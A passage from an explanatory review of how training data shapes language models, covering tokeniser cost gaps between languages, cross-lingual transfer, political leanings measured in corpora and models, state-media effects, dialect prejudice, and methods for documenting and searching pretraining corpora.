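Price tiers can make the price gap between languages wider than the gap in token counts. Google charges twice as much per token for input to Gemini 3.1 Pro once a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. Serval simulated an assistant that resends the whole conversation at every turn. The French conversation passed 200,000 tokens at turn 29, and the English one at turn 41. Between those turns, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one, although French needed only 1.41 times as many tokens.

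The ratio also matters in training, because Yoruba's 4.8% of the tokens in the earlier example would contain only about 2% of the content, measured by the length of an English translation.

Three of these authors have a commercial interest. Serval's company has built a French tokeniser, Câmara founded a company that develops language models, and Somide works for an AI company. But most of the tokenisers are public, so anyone can check the counts, and the university researchers also found large gaps.

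Câmara's ratios probably overstate how well Tucano, a Brazilian tokeniser built from Portuguese text, handles other languages. Each ratio divides a tokeniser's token count for a language by its count for English. Tucano had lower ratios than six international tokenisers for 11 of 13 languages of the global South that use the Latin alphabet. For Guarani, its ratio was 1.61, compared with 2.11 for the best of the six. But Tucano needs only 0.64 times as many tokens for Portuguese as for English, so it probably splits English finely, which lowers its ratios for other languages without reducing the number of tokens they need. Builders need the counts themselves as well as the ratios to compare tokenisers.

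### A tokeniser that puts the worst-served language first

Foroutan and colleagues changed one step in how a tokeniser learns. Before each join, their program checks which language currently gets the least text into each token, using sentences that translators have put into every language. It then makes the join that is most frequent in that language's text. Ordinary training tries to maximise the average compression over the whole corpus, while this method tries to maximise

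min over languages ℓ of CR(ℓ)

where CR(ℓ) is the amount of text per token in language ℓ.

In a test with 30 languages, inequality in the number of tokens each language needs for the same content fell by 89%, from a Gini coefficient of 0.064 to 0.007, where 0 means perfect equality. The average amount of text per token hardly changed.

To check for side effects, the team trained models with 3 billion parameters and tested them in 22 languages. Scores were higher than with an ordinary tokeniser in 14 languages and lower in six, mostly by less than the margin of error. These models used a compromise version that makes the first half of its joins in the ordinary way, so the test does not cover the most equal version. In Bengali, the models scored no better than guessing, so the test could not have detected any harm there.

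A developer has to choose the tokeniser before pretraining, and changing it afterwards helps less. When Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's tokeniser, the ratio for French fell only from 1.56 to 1.43. A simpler remedy is to change the tokeniser's training text, which can have a different mix of languages from the model's. In another of Serval's experiments, raising the French share of that text from zero to a quarter cut the ratio from about 1.8 to 1.17. Adding more French lowered the ratio little further and made English text take more tokens.

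### How American English becomes the default

Tokenisers also treat varieties of a single language unequally. Nayeem and Rafiei compared American and British English at each stage of building a model. They found that American forms are the majority in pretraining corpora, and counted how many tokens each form needs. Where the two varieties use different words, GPT-4o's tokeniser needed an average of 2.21 tokens for the American word and 2.57 for the British one. Across nine tokenisers, the British words needed 13% to 19% more tokens. Spelling differences added less, about 3% to 5% in most of the tokenisers.

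The effect on a British user's bill is slight, because few words in ordinary text differ between the varieties. Word length may also explain part of the gap, since British spellings such as "colour" often have an extra letter.

Developers often reuse tokenisers, so one company's choice can spread. StableLM 2, from a British developer, splits every word on the researchers' list exactly as GPT-4 does. When the researchers asked it for British English, the American share of its answers to formal questions fell only from 74% to 70%, while GPT-4o's fell from 79% to 45%.

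American forms are also more common in post-training data. Nayeem and Rafiei found 28.9 million uses of the listed words in 21 public datasets, and 76% of those uses were American. The American share ranged from 65% to 90% across the datasets. This may help explain why the models' preference for American English was stronger after post-training, though the study does not show how much each stage contributes.

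### Does more data help the languages left behind?

Enlarging a corpus does not by itself change a language's share of it, as Bender and colleagues warned. But a model's skill in a language does not depend only on that share, because the model can apply what it learned in one language to another, which researchers call transfer. For example, a model that has learned from English pages how vaccines work mainly needs the Yoruba words to explain it in Yoruba.

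Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments to measure it. In one set, they trained models half on a target language and half on a partner language. They then compared the tokens such a model needed, b, with the tokens that a model trained only on the target language needed to predict it equally well, d. The transfer score is

2 − b/d

If the partner language makes no difference, the mixed model needs twice as many tokens and the score is 0. If it needs only 1.5 times as many, the score is 0.5.

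English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and close relatives such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other. But the typical partner slowed learning. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a writing system and −0.39 for pairs that do not. Urdu and Pashto did worse with every partner. The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

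This interference shrinks as models grow. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a developer who wants to serve four times as many languages, without worse performance in any of them, needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then needs 32% less text, because text in one language also helps the model learn others. The estimate assumes that every language has enough text to supply an equal share without repetition, but the smallest languages do not.

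The best evidence that skill carries over between languages comes from *ATLAS*, in which Longpre and colleagues compared training a new model from scratch in a target language with continuing to train a multilingual one. The multilingual model did better until training in the target language reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few small languages have nearly that much text, and even HPLT 3.0 has only 3.2 billion tokens of Basque. The result fits the success of the Yiddish model that Katz and colleagues built on Llama. Five of the nine *ATLAS* authors work at Google, which sells multilingual models, but they report the drawbacks of adding languages as well as the benefits.

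Sedova and colleagues also found that larger models always reached a lower loss than smaller ones when trained on the same small German collection, as long as training stopped before they overfitted. A developer can therefore improve a model's German by making the model larger, without finding any new German text.

DatologyAI, which sells data curation, goes further in *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset*, its paper on the UberWeb project, and attributes much of the interference between languages to bad data. Better English text improved scores in 12 of 13 other languages, as reported earlier, and better text in those languages raised English scores by an average of 1.2%. The company then trained models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on one trillion tokens, of which only 7.75%, or about 6 billion tokens per language, came from its multilingual collection.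 These models matched other open models trained with four to ten times as much computing.

This is good evidence that curation makes training more efficient, but weaker evidence about interference. The company trained every model in the first set of experiments on two languages, with no single-language models for comparison, so the results do not show how much the two languages still interfere with each other. The comparison with other open models is also loose, because those models differ in more than their data.

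The benefits varied even among these 13 large languages. Improving only the English text raised scores by 8.6% for languages close to English, such as Spanish, French and German, and by 3.9% for more distant ones, such as Hindi and Arabic. The gap between the two groups therefore probably grew.

More data and larger models help speakers of small languages. Gaps between languages remain because the languages with the most text also gain from scale, and those that resemble English gain the most from improvements to English.

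### Skill in a language and the views of its speakers

These are all gains in skill. *ATLAS* measures how well a model predicts text. The UberWeb experiments test general knowledge, school science and reading comprehension, using largely the same questions in every language, so a model could get full marks on the Hindi versions without learning anything that only Hindi speakers write about.

Transfer can even reduce speakers' influence on a model's output in their language. When a model needs 32% less text per language to reach the same loss, more of its output in each language draws on text written by speakers of other languages. This is harmless for facts such as the boiling point of water, but a fluent Yoruba answer about how to raise children, who should inherit land or what counts as rude may simply reflect the assumptions of English-speaking writers. Only tests of opinions can show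 how often this happens.

Sampling weights can make a small collection count for more, but the extra weight goes to the people who wrote it. For the many languages whose web text is mainly Bible translations and Wikipedia, training on that text fifteen times would mostly teach the model more scripture and encyclopedia articles. The model would still need text from other speakers to learn what they think.

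## Testing whose views the finished model expresses

Polling organisations have asked carefully chosen samples of the public thousands of questions. Researchers can ask a language model the same questions and see whose answers are closest to the model's. Such tests have found consistent leanings, and a few experiments have traced some of them to the training text.

### Comparing a model with a poll

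*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a test that compares models with 60 groups of Americans on topics from abortion to automation. It uses 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to each option's letter as the next token, rather than asking it for a written answer. They excluded the option of declining to answer and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1, so a single model has a spread of answers, as a group of people does.

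The next step is to measure how far apart two spreads are. The options usually have an order, such as "a great deal", "some" and "not at all", and a model one step away from a group should count as closer than a model two steps away. The distance is therefore calculated from running totals. Suppose that 50% of a group choose the first option, 30% the second and 20% the third, while the model gives them 80%, 15% and 5%.

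| | First option | First or second | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Model | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Gap | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.45. With three options the largest possible sum is 2, which occurs when the whole group picks the first option and the model always picks the last. Dividing 0.45 by 2 gives a distance of 0.225. For N options, the formula is

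distance = Σₖ |Gₖ − Mₖ| / (N − 1)

where Gₖ and Mₖ are the shares of the group's and the model's answers that fall among the first k options. Santurkar and colleagues subtract the distance from 1 and average over all questions, so a perfect match scores 1 and this example scores 0.775.

They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company. The table shows the scores of an OpenAI base model and a later, post-trained OpenAI model.

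| Group of Americans | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base models best matched people with moderate views and low incomes, while OpenAI's post-trained models best matched people who were liberal, educated and well off. This fits OpenAI's report that many annotators for an earlier model had degrees and almost none were over 65. AI21's post-trained model stayed close to the base models, so post-training does not always have this effect. None of the nine models was a good match for people over 65, widowed people or frequent churchgoers.

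The overall level of a score is harder to interpret than the differences between groups. The post-trained model scored lower than the base model for every group in the table, probably because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. In the three-option example, a model that always picks the group's most common answer scores 0.65, while a model that picks at random scores 0.85. A high score can therefore come from near-random answers instead of agreement with the group, which may explain why ada, a small and weak base model, had the highest scores for every income and political group. The differences between groups can also mislead, because random answers come closest to those of whichever group is most evenly divided.

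Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Their test, GlobalOpinionQA, uses questions from international surveys. The model they tested gave answers closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to those of that language's speakers. This supports the worry that a fluent answer in Yoruba may reflect the assumptions of English-speaking writers.

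Multiple choice also forces a model to take a side. Santurkar and colleagues found refusal rates as low as 1% to 2%, even among models whose developers had encouraged them not to take a stance on contentious issues. Someone who asks an assistant for help with an essay on gun laws gives it no options to choose from, and the assistant may set out both sides. Answers can also change with the wording of a question or the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated their tests with other layouts and orders, but a result from a single wording is not very reliable.

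Users can ask a model to answer as a member of a group. When Santurkar and colleagues did this for 22 groups, most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the group's views. The improvement was roughly equal for all groups, so the models still matched some of them better than others.

### Counting left and right in the training data

Polling a model can show its political leaning but not where that leaning came from. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the politics of three models with that of their training text. They chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia because each has a public corpus and the three corpora hardly overlap. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets. Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labeled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral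 by the standards of American politics.

| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
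| Preferred answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, though at least 93% of each dataset's documents are neutral. Both cover many of the same subjects, such as climate change and relations with China. Minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing come up mainly in left-leaning documents, and taxation, Christianity and gun laws mainly in right-leaning ones.

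The ratios depend on how accurately the two labeling models classify text. On news articles that people had rated, the models correctly identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. If they miss left-leaning web pages at a similar rate, the true ratios are higher than the table shows.

Neutral pages mislabeled as political could distort the ratios in either direction. The labeling models wrongly gave a political label to 14% of the neutral news articles. Their error rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, because they gave such a label to only 6% of Dolma 3. But even a 1% error rate would account for about a sixth of those labels. If the models tended to label neutral pages about recycling or women's health as "left", the left's lead would be smaller than it looks. Ceron and colleagues also tested the method on web documents, but that test set contained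 no neutral pages.

To support the result, the researchers counted documents from well-known American news sites. In the three datasets that record web addresses, left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of the documents from sites on their list. But 74 of the 94 outlets on the list, or 79%, lean left, so an equal number of documents from every outlet would give nearly the same figure.

The second half of the study concerns positions on eight policy issues. GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, judged whether documents supported or opposed each policy. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the dataset's score is

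(S − O) / (S + O)

which runs from −1 to 1. These are the counts for RefinedWeb, with the scores worked out from them.

| Policy | Support | Oppose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 0.59 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, protection of minorities) | 2,044 | 641 | 0.52 |
| Larger welfare state | 658 | 310 | 0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
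| Law and order | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts, less debt) | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets, deregulation) | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

RefinedWeb leans left on every issue, but by very different amounts. On migration the two sides are nearly even.

Ceron and colleagues measured the models' positions using 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One statement calls for free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week. They guarded against the effects of wording by writing six versions of each statement, including a negated one, and combining each version with 12 instructions. They collected 30 answers to each of the 72 combinations, or 2,160 per statement.

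The models mostly supported the four policies at the top of the table and opposed the two at the bottom. Most had no clear position on law and order. Pythia was the main exception, with a slight preference for restricting migration. Ceron and colleagues then correlated each model's scores with those of its training data across the eight issues. The correlation averaged 0.88 over seven model-dataset pairs, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 for OLMo 3 and was 0.88 for Falcon 2. Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attributed to its many invalid answers.

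### Why a correlation of 0.88 does not settle the cause

Eight issues make a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98, and the interval for Pythia includes zero. Five of the seven pairs involve OLMo 3, so the pairs are not independent tests.

The eight issues are also split evenly between policies that the left tends to favour and policies that the right does. A hypothetical model that supported the first four and opposed the other four, always with the same strength, would have positions that correlate with RefinedWeb's scores at 0.91. That is slightly higher than the correlation for Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb. A high correlation therefore shows that a model and a dataset lean the same way overall, but it hardly tests whether the model follows its data from issue to issue.

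The correlation also doesn't show that a model's answers reflect its own corpus in particular. The scores of RefinedWeb, Falcon 2's training data, and the Pile, Pythia's training data, correlate at 0.997, so Falcon 2's answers must match the Pile almost as well as they match RefinedWeb. Something else could also push both models and datasets to the left. People who write at length in English on the web may differ from the general public in some of the same ways that post-training annotators do. A language model judged the documents, so its own leaning could also have influenced the datasets' scores. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association.

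The document counts are more informative than the correlation, and they complicate Bender and colleagues' claim that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are overrepresented in the English training data. Open hostility to minorities is not the prevailing view in either RefinedWeb or the Pile. Among documents that take a position on civil rights and the protection of minorities, 76% of those in RefinedWeb are in favour, as are 75% of those in the Pile, which dates from about the same time as the 2021 paper.

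This does not refute the claim, because Ceron and colleagues had no poll of the population to compare with, and a view that takes up 5% of a corpus is overrepresented if only 2% of people hold it. Documents labeled neutral can also contain stereotypes, as when a news report describes a politician's clothes because she is a woman.

A left-leaning corpus can also favour minority rights while containing little writing by marginalised people, if most of it is what educated, well-off people write about them. This evidence fits the general idea of a hegemonic viewpoint better than it fits Bender and colleagues' list of the specific views it includes.

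### Changing the data and testing again

The direct way to test for a cause is to change the training text, keep everything else the same and see whether the answers change. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, did this with two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They collected six sets of text of similar size, three from news outlets and three from Reddit forums, with a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning set from each source. After removing posts that a classifier labelled hateful, they continued pretraining a separate copy of each model on each set.

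The copies were then given the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that produces a social score and an economic score, each from −10 to 10. Higher scores are more conservative. Training on left-leaning text generally lowered the scores, and training on right-leaning text raised them. The largest change came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which lowered RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03.

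Most of the other changes were small. Reddit posts changed RoBERTa's social score by an average of 1.60 points, and news articles by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the scores to the extremes, which suggests that a model's earlier pretraining limits how far later data can shift it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that critics find the political compass test's statements vague and that the test concentrates on Western debates.

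The added text also affected tasks that don't involve stating opinions. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned four of the RoBERTa copies to detect hate speech. The copy trained on right-leaning Reddit posts was the worst of the four at recognising hate speech against Black people and the best at recognising it against white people, though the gaps between best and worst were only about two percentage points. Combining the predictions of copies with different leanings gave better results than the best single copy.

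Text can even carry the opinions of a particular audience. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (2023), Chu, Andreas and colleagues adapted models to the output of news sites, television broadcasts or radio shows. The models' answers helped predict how people who followed the same media had answered American surveys about COVID-19 and the economy. The predictions were more accurate for people who followed the media closely.

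The most thorough experiment concerns Chinese state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, whose training data contained very little Chinese. They continued pretraining separate copies on three sets of Chinese documents. The first set was newspaper articles that the government had scripted, the second was unscripted state-controlled news matched to the first by topic and date, and the third was a random sample of other web pages. Every copy then received the same post-training in English.

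The copies gave noticeably different answers when the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy.

| Text added to Llama 2 | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| 64,000 random web pages | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| 64,000 unscripted news articles | No, it has a hybrid system |
| 64,000 scripted news articles | No, it is a democracy |

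Waight and colleagues asked each copy 144 questions about China and had GPT-4o judge whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the government. All three sets of documents made favourable answers more common, and the scripted articles had the strongest effect. After training on only 6,400 of them, the copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, though this figure doesn't measure how much more favourable its answers were. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to Japanese and to Chinese in traditional characters, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese.

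This is good evidence that the added text caused the effect, because the copies differed in nothing else. The unscripted news also helps separate the effect of the government's wording from the effect of training on Chinese news in general. But the effect would probably not be the same size in ordinary pretraining. The scripted articles came last, when text tends to have more influence, and Llama 2's earlier training included little other Chinese text to balance them. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1, but they stress that nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

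Waight and colleagues found text that overlaps heavily with state-coordinated articles in 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a large open corpus. Only 12% of those documents came from known government or news sites, so an audit that identifies state media by web address, as Li and colleagues' did, will miss most of them.

### Asking the same question in two languages

Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they looked for a pattern that state media in the training data should produce. If a model relies most on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, its answers about China's government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing the original language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time for other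 questions, which is no better than guessing. The same pattern appeared when a language model was used to judge answers to questions that real users had asked ChatGPT.

They then compared 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, questions in the national language tended to get answers more favourable to the government than the same questions in English. In countries with a free press there was little difference, or a slight one in the opposite direction.

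The models in that comparison are now out of date, but the researchers have repeated it with newer ones. The team's Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, reports that the pattern also holds for GPT-5.5 across 38 countries. This seems to conflict with the GlobalOpinionQA result, in which changing the language of a question did not reliably bring answers closer to the opinions of that language's speakers. The two results are compatible if the language of a question steers a model towards what people publish in that language. Where the state controls the press, that may differ a great deal from what people think.

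The comparison between countries only shows a correlation, so state media may not be the cause. People in a country with little press freedom may write more favourably about their government for other reasons, such as fear or sincere support.

Laws can also affect a model's answers directly. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) points out that Chinese regulations require companies to restrict politically sensitive content, whatever is in the corpus. When Waight and colleagues compared the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answers were more favourable to China on 99% of the prompts. Training text, post-training and regulation could all have contributed. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), which compares models' ratings of political figures, has the same difficulty separating causes, because a developer's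 region affects its choice of data, supported languages and moderation rules at once.

### How much post-training changes

OLMo 3 is one of the few models that outsiders can study at each stage from pretraining through post-training, along with the data used at that stage. Ceron and colleagues tested the base model, the version trained on example answers, and the version trained on preferred answers. The model's positions pointed the same way at every stage and differed only in strength.

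About 2.5% of the post-training documents contained political material, compared with 5.4% of the pretraining documents. But the political material in the post-training data leaned further left, and the example answers expressed a significantly stronger position than the pretraining data on five of the eight issues. This suggests that the model's political leaning came from pretraining and that post-training strengthened it.

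Part of the apparent strengthening of opinions may only reflect models getting better at answering questions. Base models often fail to follow instructions and give inconsistent answers, which pulls their scores towards zero. Fixing these failures would move the scores away from zero even if the model's opinions had not changed.

Santurkar and colleagues also found that OpenAI's older base models were closest to moderates, while the post-trained ones were closest to liberals. The post-trained models' answers also varied less. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the most common answer among liberals and moderates and did not reflect the disagreement within those groups. Its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, higher than any real group of Democrats would give him. A developer who checked only whether the model's most likely answer matched the group's most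 common one would have concluded that it represented Democrats very well.

On religion, however, the same model was closest to conservatives. A single label such as "liberal" hides such differences between topics, so a developer needs results for each one.

Experiments show that a little post-training can change the opinions a model expresses. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a small amount of ideologically biased training data shifted a model's positions, and the shift carried over to other topics. Ceron and colleagues mention research in which changing a model's politics in one language also affected its answers in others. Annotators who work only in English may therefore help decide what an assistant says about politics in a language with few speakers.

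Post-training is most useful for questions that someone has thought to ask. The corpus affects everything else a model has learned to associate with a group, including associations no annotator has looked for.

### Prejudice that opinion questions miss

Researchers can use dialect to test for such hidden associations. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues borrowed a method from research on human prejudice, in which listeners judge the same speaker in two dialects. They gave models short texts in African American English and standard American English, many of them pairs with the same meaning, and, without mentioning race, asked what the writer was like.

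The models linked writers of African American English with more negative traits than people had attributed to African Americans in any earlier experiment on stereotypes, including those from the 1930s. They also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder trial where the only information about the defendant was a text they had written, the models chose the death penalty about 28% of the time when the text was in African American English and 23% when it was in standard English.

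When the researchers asked the models directly about African Americans, the descriptions were much more positive. Training on human feedback improved these descriptions but did not reduce the prejudice against the dialect. Annotators who see a racist statement can mark it down, but they are unlikely to notice that a model recommends a worse job to someone who writes "he be working". An opinion survey would also miss this prejudice, because it measures only stated views.

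The invented trial is far from any real use of a language model, and the models date from 2023 or earlier. A later study, *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025), found similar prejudice in German. It compared standard German with seven regional dialects. All the models tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits and treated them worse in hypothetical decisions.

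Unlike in the American study, telling a model that someone speaks a German dialect increased the bias more than showing it a text in that dialect. Post-training may have taught models to be more careful about race than about Bavarians. A developer therefore has to test for bias both when the prompt names the group and when it only shows the group's way of writing.

Neither study changed a training corpus, so neither can show how much of the prejudice came from pretraining. Web text is a plausible source, given the commercial imitations of African American English that Deas and colleagues found. Filters that remove most of the dialect may also leave a model with more text about its speakers than by them. To test this, a developer could adapt the method of Feng and colleagues and continue pretraining three copies of one model, one on ordinary conversation in the dialect, one on imitations of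 it and one on standard English. The developer would then give all three copies the same paired texts.

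## Documenting the corpus

Researchers could compare the politics of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia with the models' training text because the developers had published it. For most other models, outsiders have only the developer's description of the data. If that description lacks detail, they can't check which groups' text was removed at each step. Bender and colleagues argued that beyond a certain size, even the developer can no longer document a dataset well, a problem they called documentation debt.

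### What a good record contains

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet in 2018, and it remains one of the usual starting points for documenting a dataset. Named after the sheets that come with electronic components, it lists questions for the people who build a dataset: why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what others should use it for, and who will maintain it.

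Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement, which focuses on the people behind the text. It records the language variety and the situation in which people wrote or spoke. It also records the age, gender, ethnicity, first language and social class of the writers or speakers, and the same details for any annotators.

A data statement suits a collection like Te Hiku's recordings, whose makers can ask the speakers about themselves. A builder who filled one in for a web crawl would have to write "unknown" on most lines, but omitting those lines would be worse, because readers would not know whether anyone had looked. A useful record for a web corpus combines the two proposals and follows the steps in which the corpus was built.

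| Part of the record | What the builder writes down |
|---|---|
| Sources | Every archive, list of sites and licensed collection, with dates and token counts |
| Writers | Languages, varieties and countries where known, how the builder labelled them, and how often the labels are wrong |
| Consent | Licences, which sites refused crawlers, and when the builder checked |
| Filters | Settings or code, pages before and after, and removal rates for each group checked |
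| Weights | How often each part appears in training |
| Known gaps | Groups with little or no text, and groups that nobody checked |

The entries on filters need the most care. If a quality classifier kept 12% of all pages but only 5% of pages from personal blogs, blogs' share of the corpus fell to 5/12, or 42%, of what it had been. Readers can calculate this drop if the record includes both rates, but not from the overall rate alone.

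Builders should also save a random sample of the pages that each filter removes, because the finished corpus doesn't show what was removed. To measure what C4's word list deleted, Dodge and colleagues had to compare C4 with a version made without the list. A sample of ten thousand pages per filter would take up almost no storage and let other people repeat such a check in days. If copyright or personal data rule out publication, builders can let researchers read the sample under an agreement.

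### What it costs to read a corpus

Bender and colleagues propose collecting only as much text as the documentation budget covers. If documenting a corpus meant reading it, that rule would exclude every large language model. A corpus the size of Apertus's, 15 trillion tokens, holds about 11 trillion words at a rough English average of 0.75 words per token. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take 750 million hours, or about 375,000 working years, and would cost $15 billion at $20 an hour.

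A random sample is far cheaper. The number of pages needed to estimate a share p to within a margin m, nineteen times out of twenty, is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

The required sample size is largest when the proportion being estimated is one half. For a margin of error of one percentage point at 95% confidence, it is then 9,604 pages. If a page has 750 words and takes three minutes to read, one person can read the sample in 480 hours, or twelve 40-hour weeks.

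Sampling still works poorly for small groups. If a group wrote one in every 100,000 pages of the corpus, a sample of 9,604 pages would contain only 0.1 of its pages on average. To get an average of even 100, the builder would have to read 10 million pages, which would take one person 250 years.

A language model can do the reading instead. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, running one over all 15 trillion tokens would cost $1.5 million, a ten-thousandth of the cost of human readers. A large developer could afford that, which weakens the 2021 argument more than anything else here. But the labels would have the same problem as collections of rare languages, where false matches can far outnumber correct ones. If the corpus has 15 billion pages, the group wrote 150,000 of them. A model that finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would return 135,000 correct pages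 and about 15 million wrong ones.

### Searching the whole corpus

Searching a corpus for a group's known websites, names or turns of phrase can find relevant text even when it is rare. In 2023, Elazar and colleagues released *What's In My Big Data?* (WIMBD), which divides the work of counting across an entire corpus among many machines and has an index for looking up words, like a web search engine's. They ran 16 kinds of analysis on ten corpora and found, for instance, that about half the documents in the RedPajama corpus were duplicates.

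Infini-gram, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, counts phrases of any length. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the text "the cat saw the dog", the order is "cat saw the dog", "dog", "saw the dog", "the cat saw the dog" and "the dog". The two positions that start with "the" are next to each other. All occurrences of any phrase form one unbroken block like this, so the program can count them by finding the block's two ends. To find each end, it checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain that end, and repeats. For 5 trillion tokens, this takes about 43 steps per end and a fraction of a second in total.

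Such a search can establish that a phrase never occurs in a corpus, which no sample can do. It also makes sampling useful again by narrowing the corpus to the relevant pages. If a search for a group's known websites finds 150,000 pages, the builder could read a random 384 of them in about 19 hours. That is enough to estimate, to within five percentage points, the share of any kind of page, such as sermons, advertisements or personal writing.

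People searching a corpus still have to know what to look for. A search for a community's name finds mostly what other people wrote about it, so it measures how the community is portrayed better than how much of the community's own writing the corpus contains. A dialect's grammar is a better clue to who is writing, but a search for "he be working" would return song lyrics and companies' imitations of the dialect along with real conversation. None of these tools can find pages that a filter deleted or a crawler never fetched, unless the corpus builder has indexed those too.

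OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds stretches of an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows the documents they occur in. The search covers trillions of tokens and takes seconds. A user who gets a strange claim about a minority can check whether the same words appear in the training data and which documents contain them.

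OLMoTrace finds training documents that match a model's output, but a match does not prove that the document caused the output. Matlin and colleagues distinguish sources that support an output from data that shaped the model's behaviour, and OLMoTrace identifies only the first kind. Many of the behaviours that matter for representation have no single source. For example, if a model writes "elevator" by default, it does so because "elevator" outnumbers "lift" across millions of pages.

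Finding the data that shaped a behaviour is much harder, even with access to the whole corpus. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small model on a billion tokens and estimated how much each document contributed to its toxic output. Removing the worst 10% of documents reduced toxic output by 10% at most. Removing half reduced it by 33% and made the model clearly worse at predicting text. The estimates partly reflected shared function words and odd tokens in harmless pages. When the researchers penalised small clusters of suspect tokens instead of removing documents, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level.

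Search tools have largely made up for missing documentation of what public corpora contain, but only for questions that someone thinks to ask. They have helped much less in tracing a model's faults to their source, and outsiders cannot use them on private corpora.

### What developers disclose

In *What Carries Forward?* (October 2026), Islam and Zaman measured how much developers disclose about pretraining and whether newer releases are documented as well as older ones. They covered 41 releases, or groups of variants, from 17 model families. Of these, 27 were open-weight and 14 were fully open, meaning that the developer also gave substantial access to training code and data. They scored each release on 24 yes-or-no criteria, worth one point each, using technical reports, model cards, repositories and other official documents. A language model made provisional judgments, and both researchers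 checked all of them.

The average score was 8.9 out of 24. Open-weight models scored between 1 and 10, with an average of 5.2, and fully open ones between 14 and 18, with an average of 16.1. Access to code and data determined a model's group and also earned it points, which explains part of the gap. The results for single criteria are therefore more informative.

| Information about the pretraining data | Open-weight releases (of 27) | Fully open releases (of 14) |
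|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | 23 | 14 |
| Purpose of each processing step | 14 | 14 |
| How each step works | 6 | 14 |
| Ways of acquiring data | 5 | 14 |
| Largest public datasets | 1 | 8 |
| Shares of languages | 2 | 0 |
| Shares of subjects or kinds of site | 0 | 3 |
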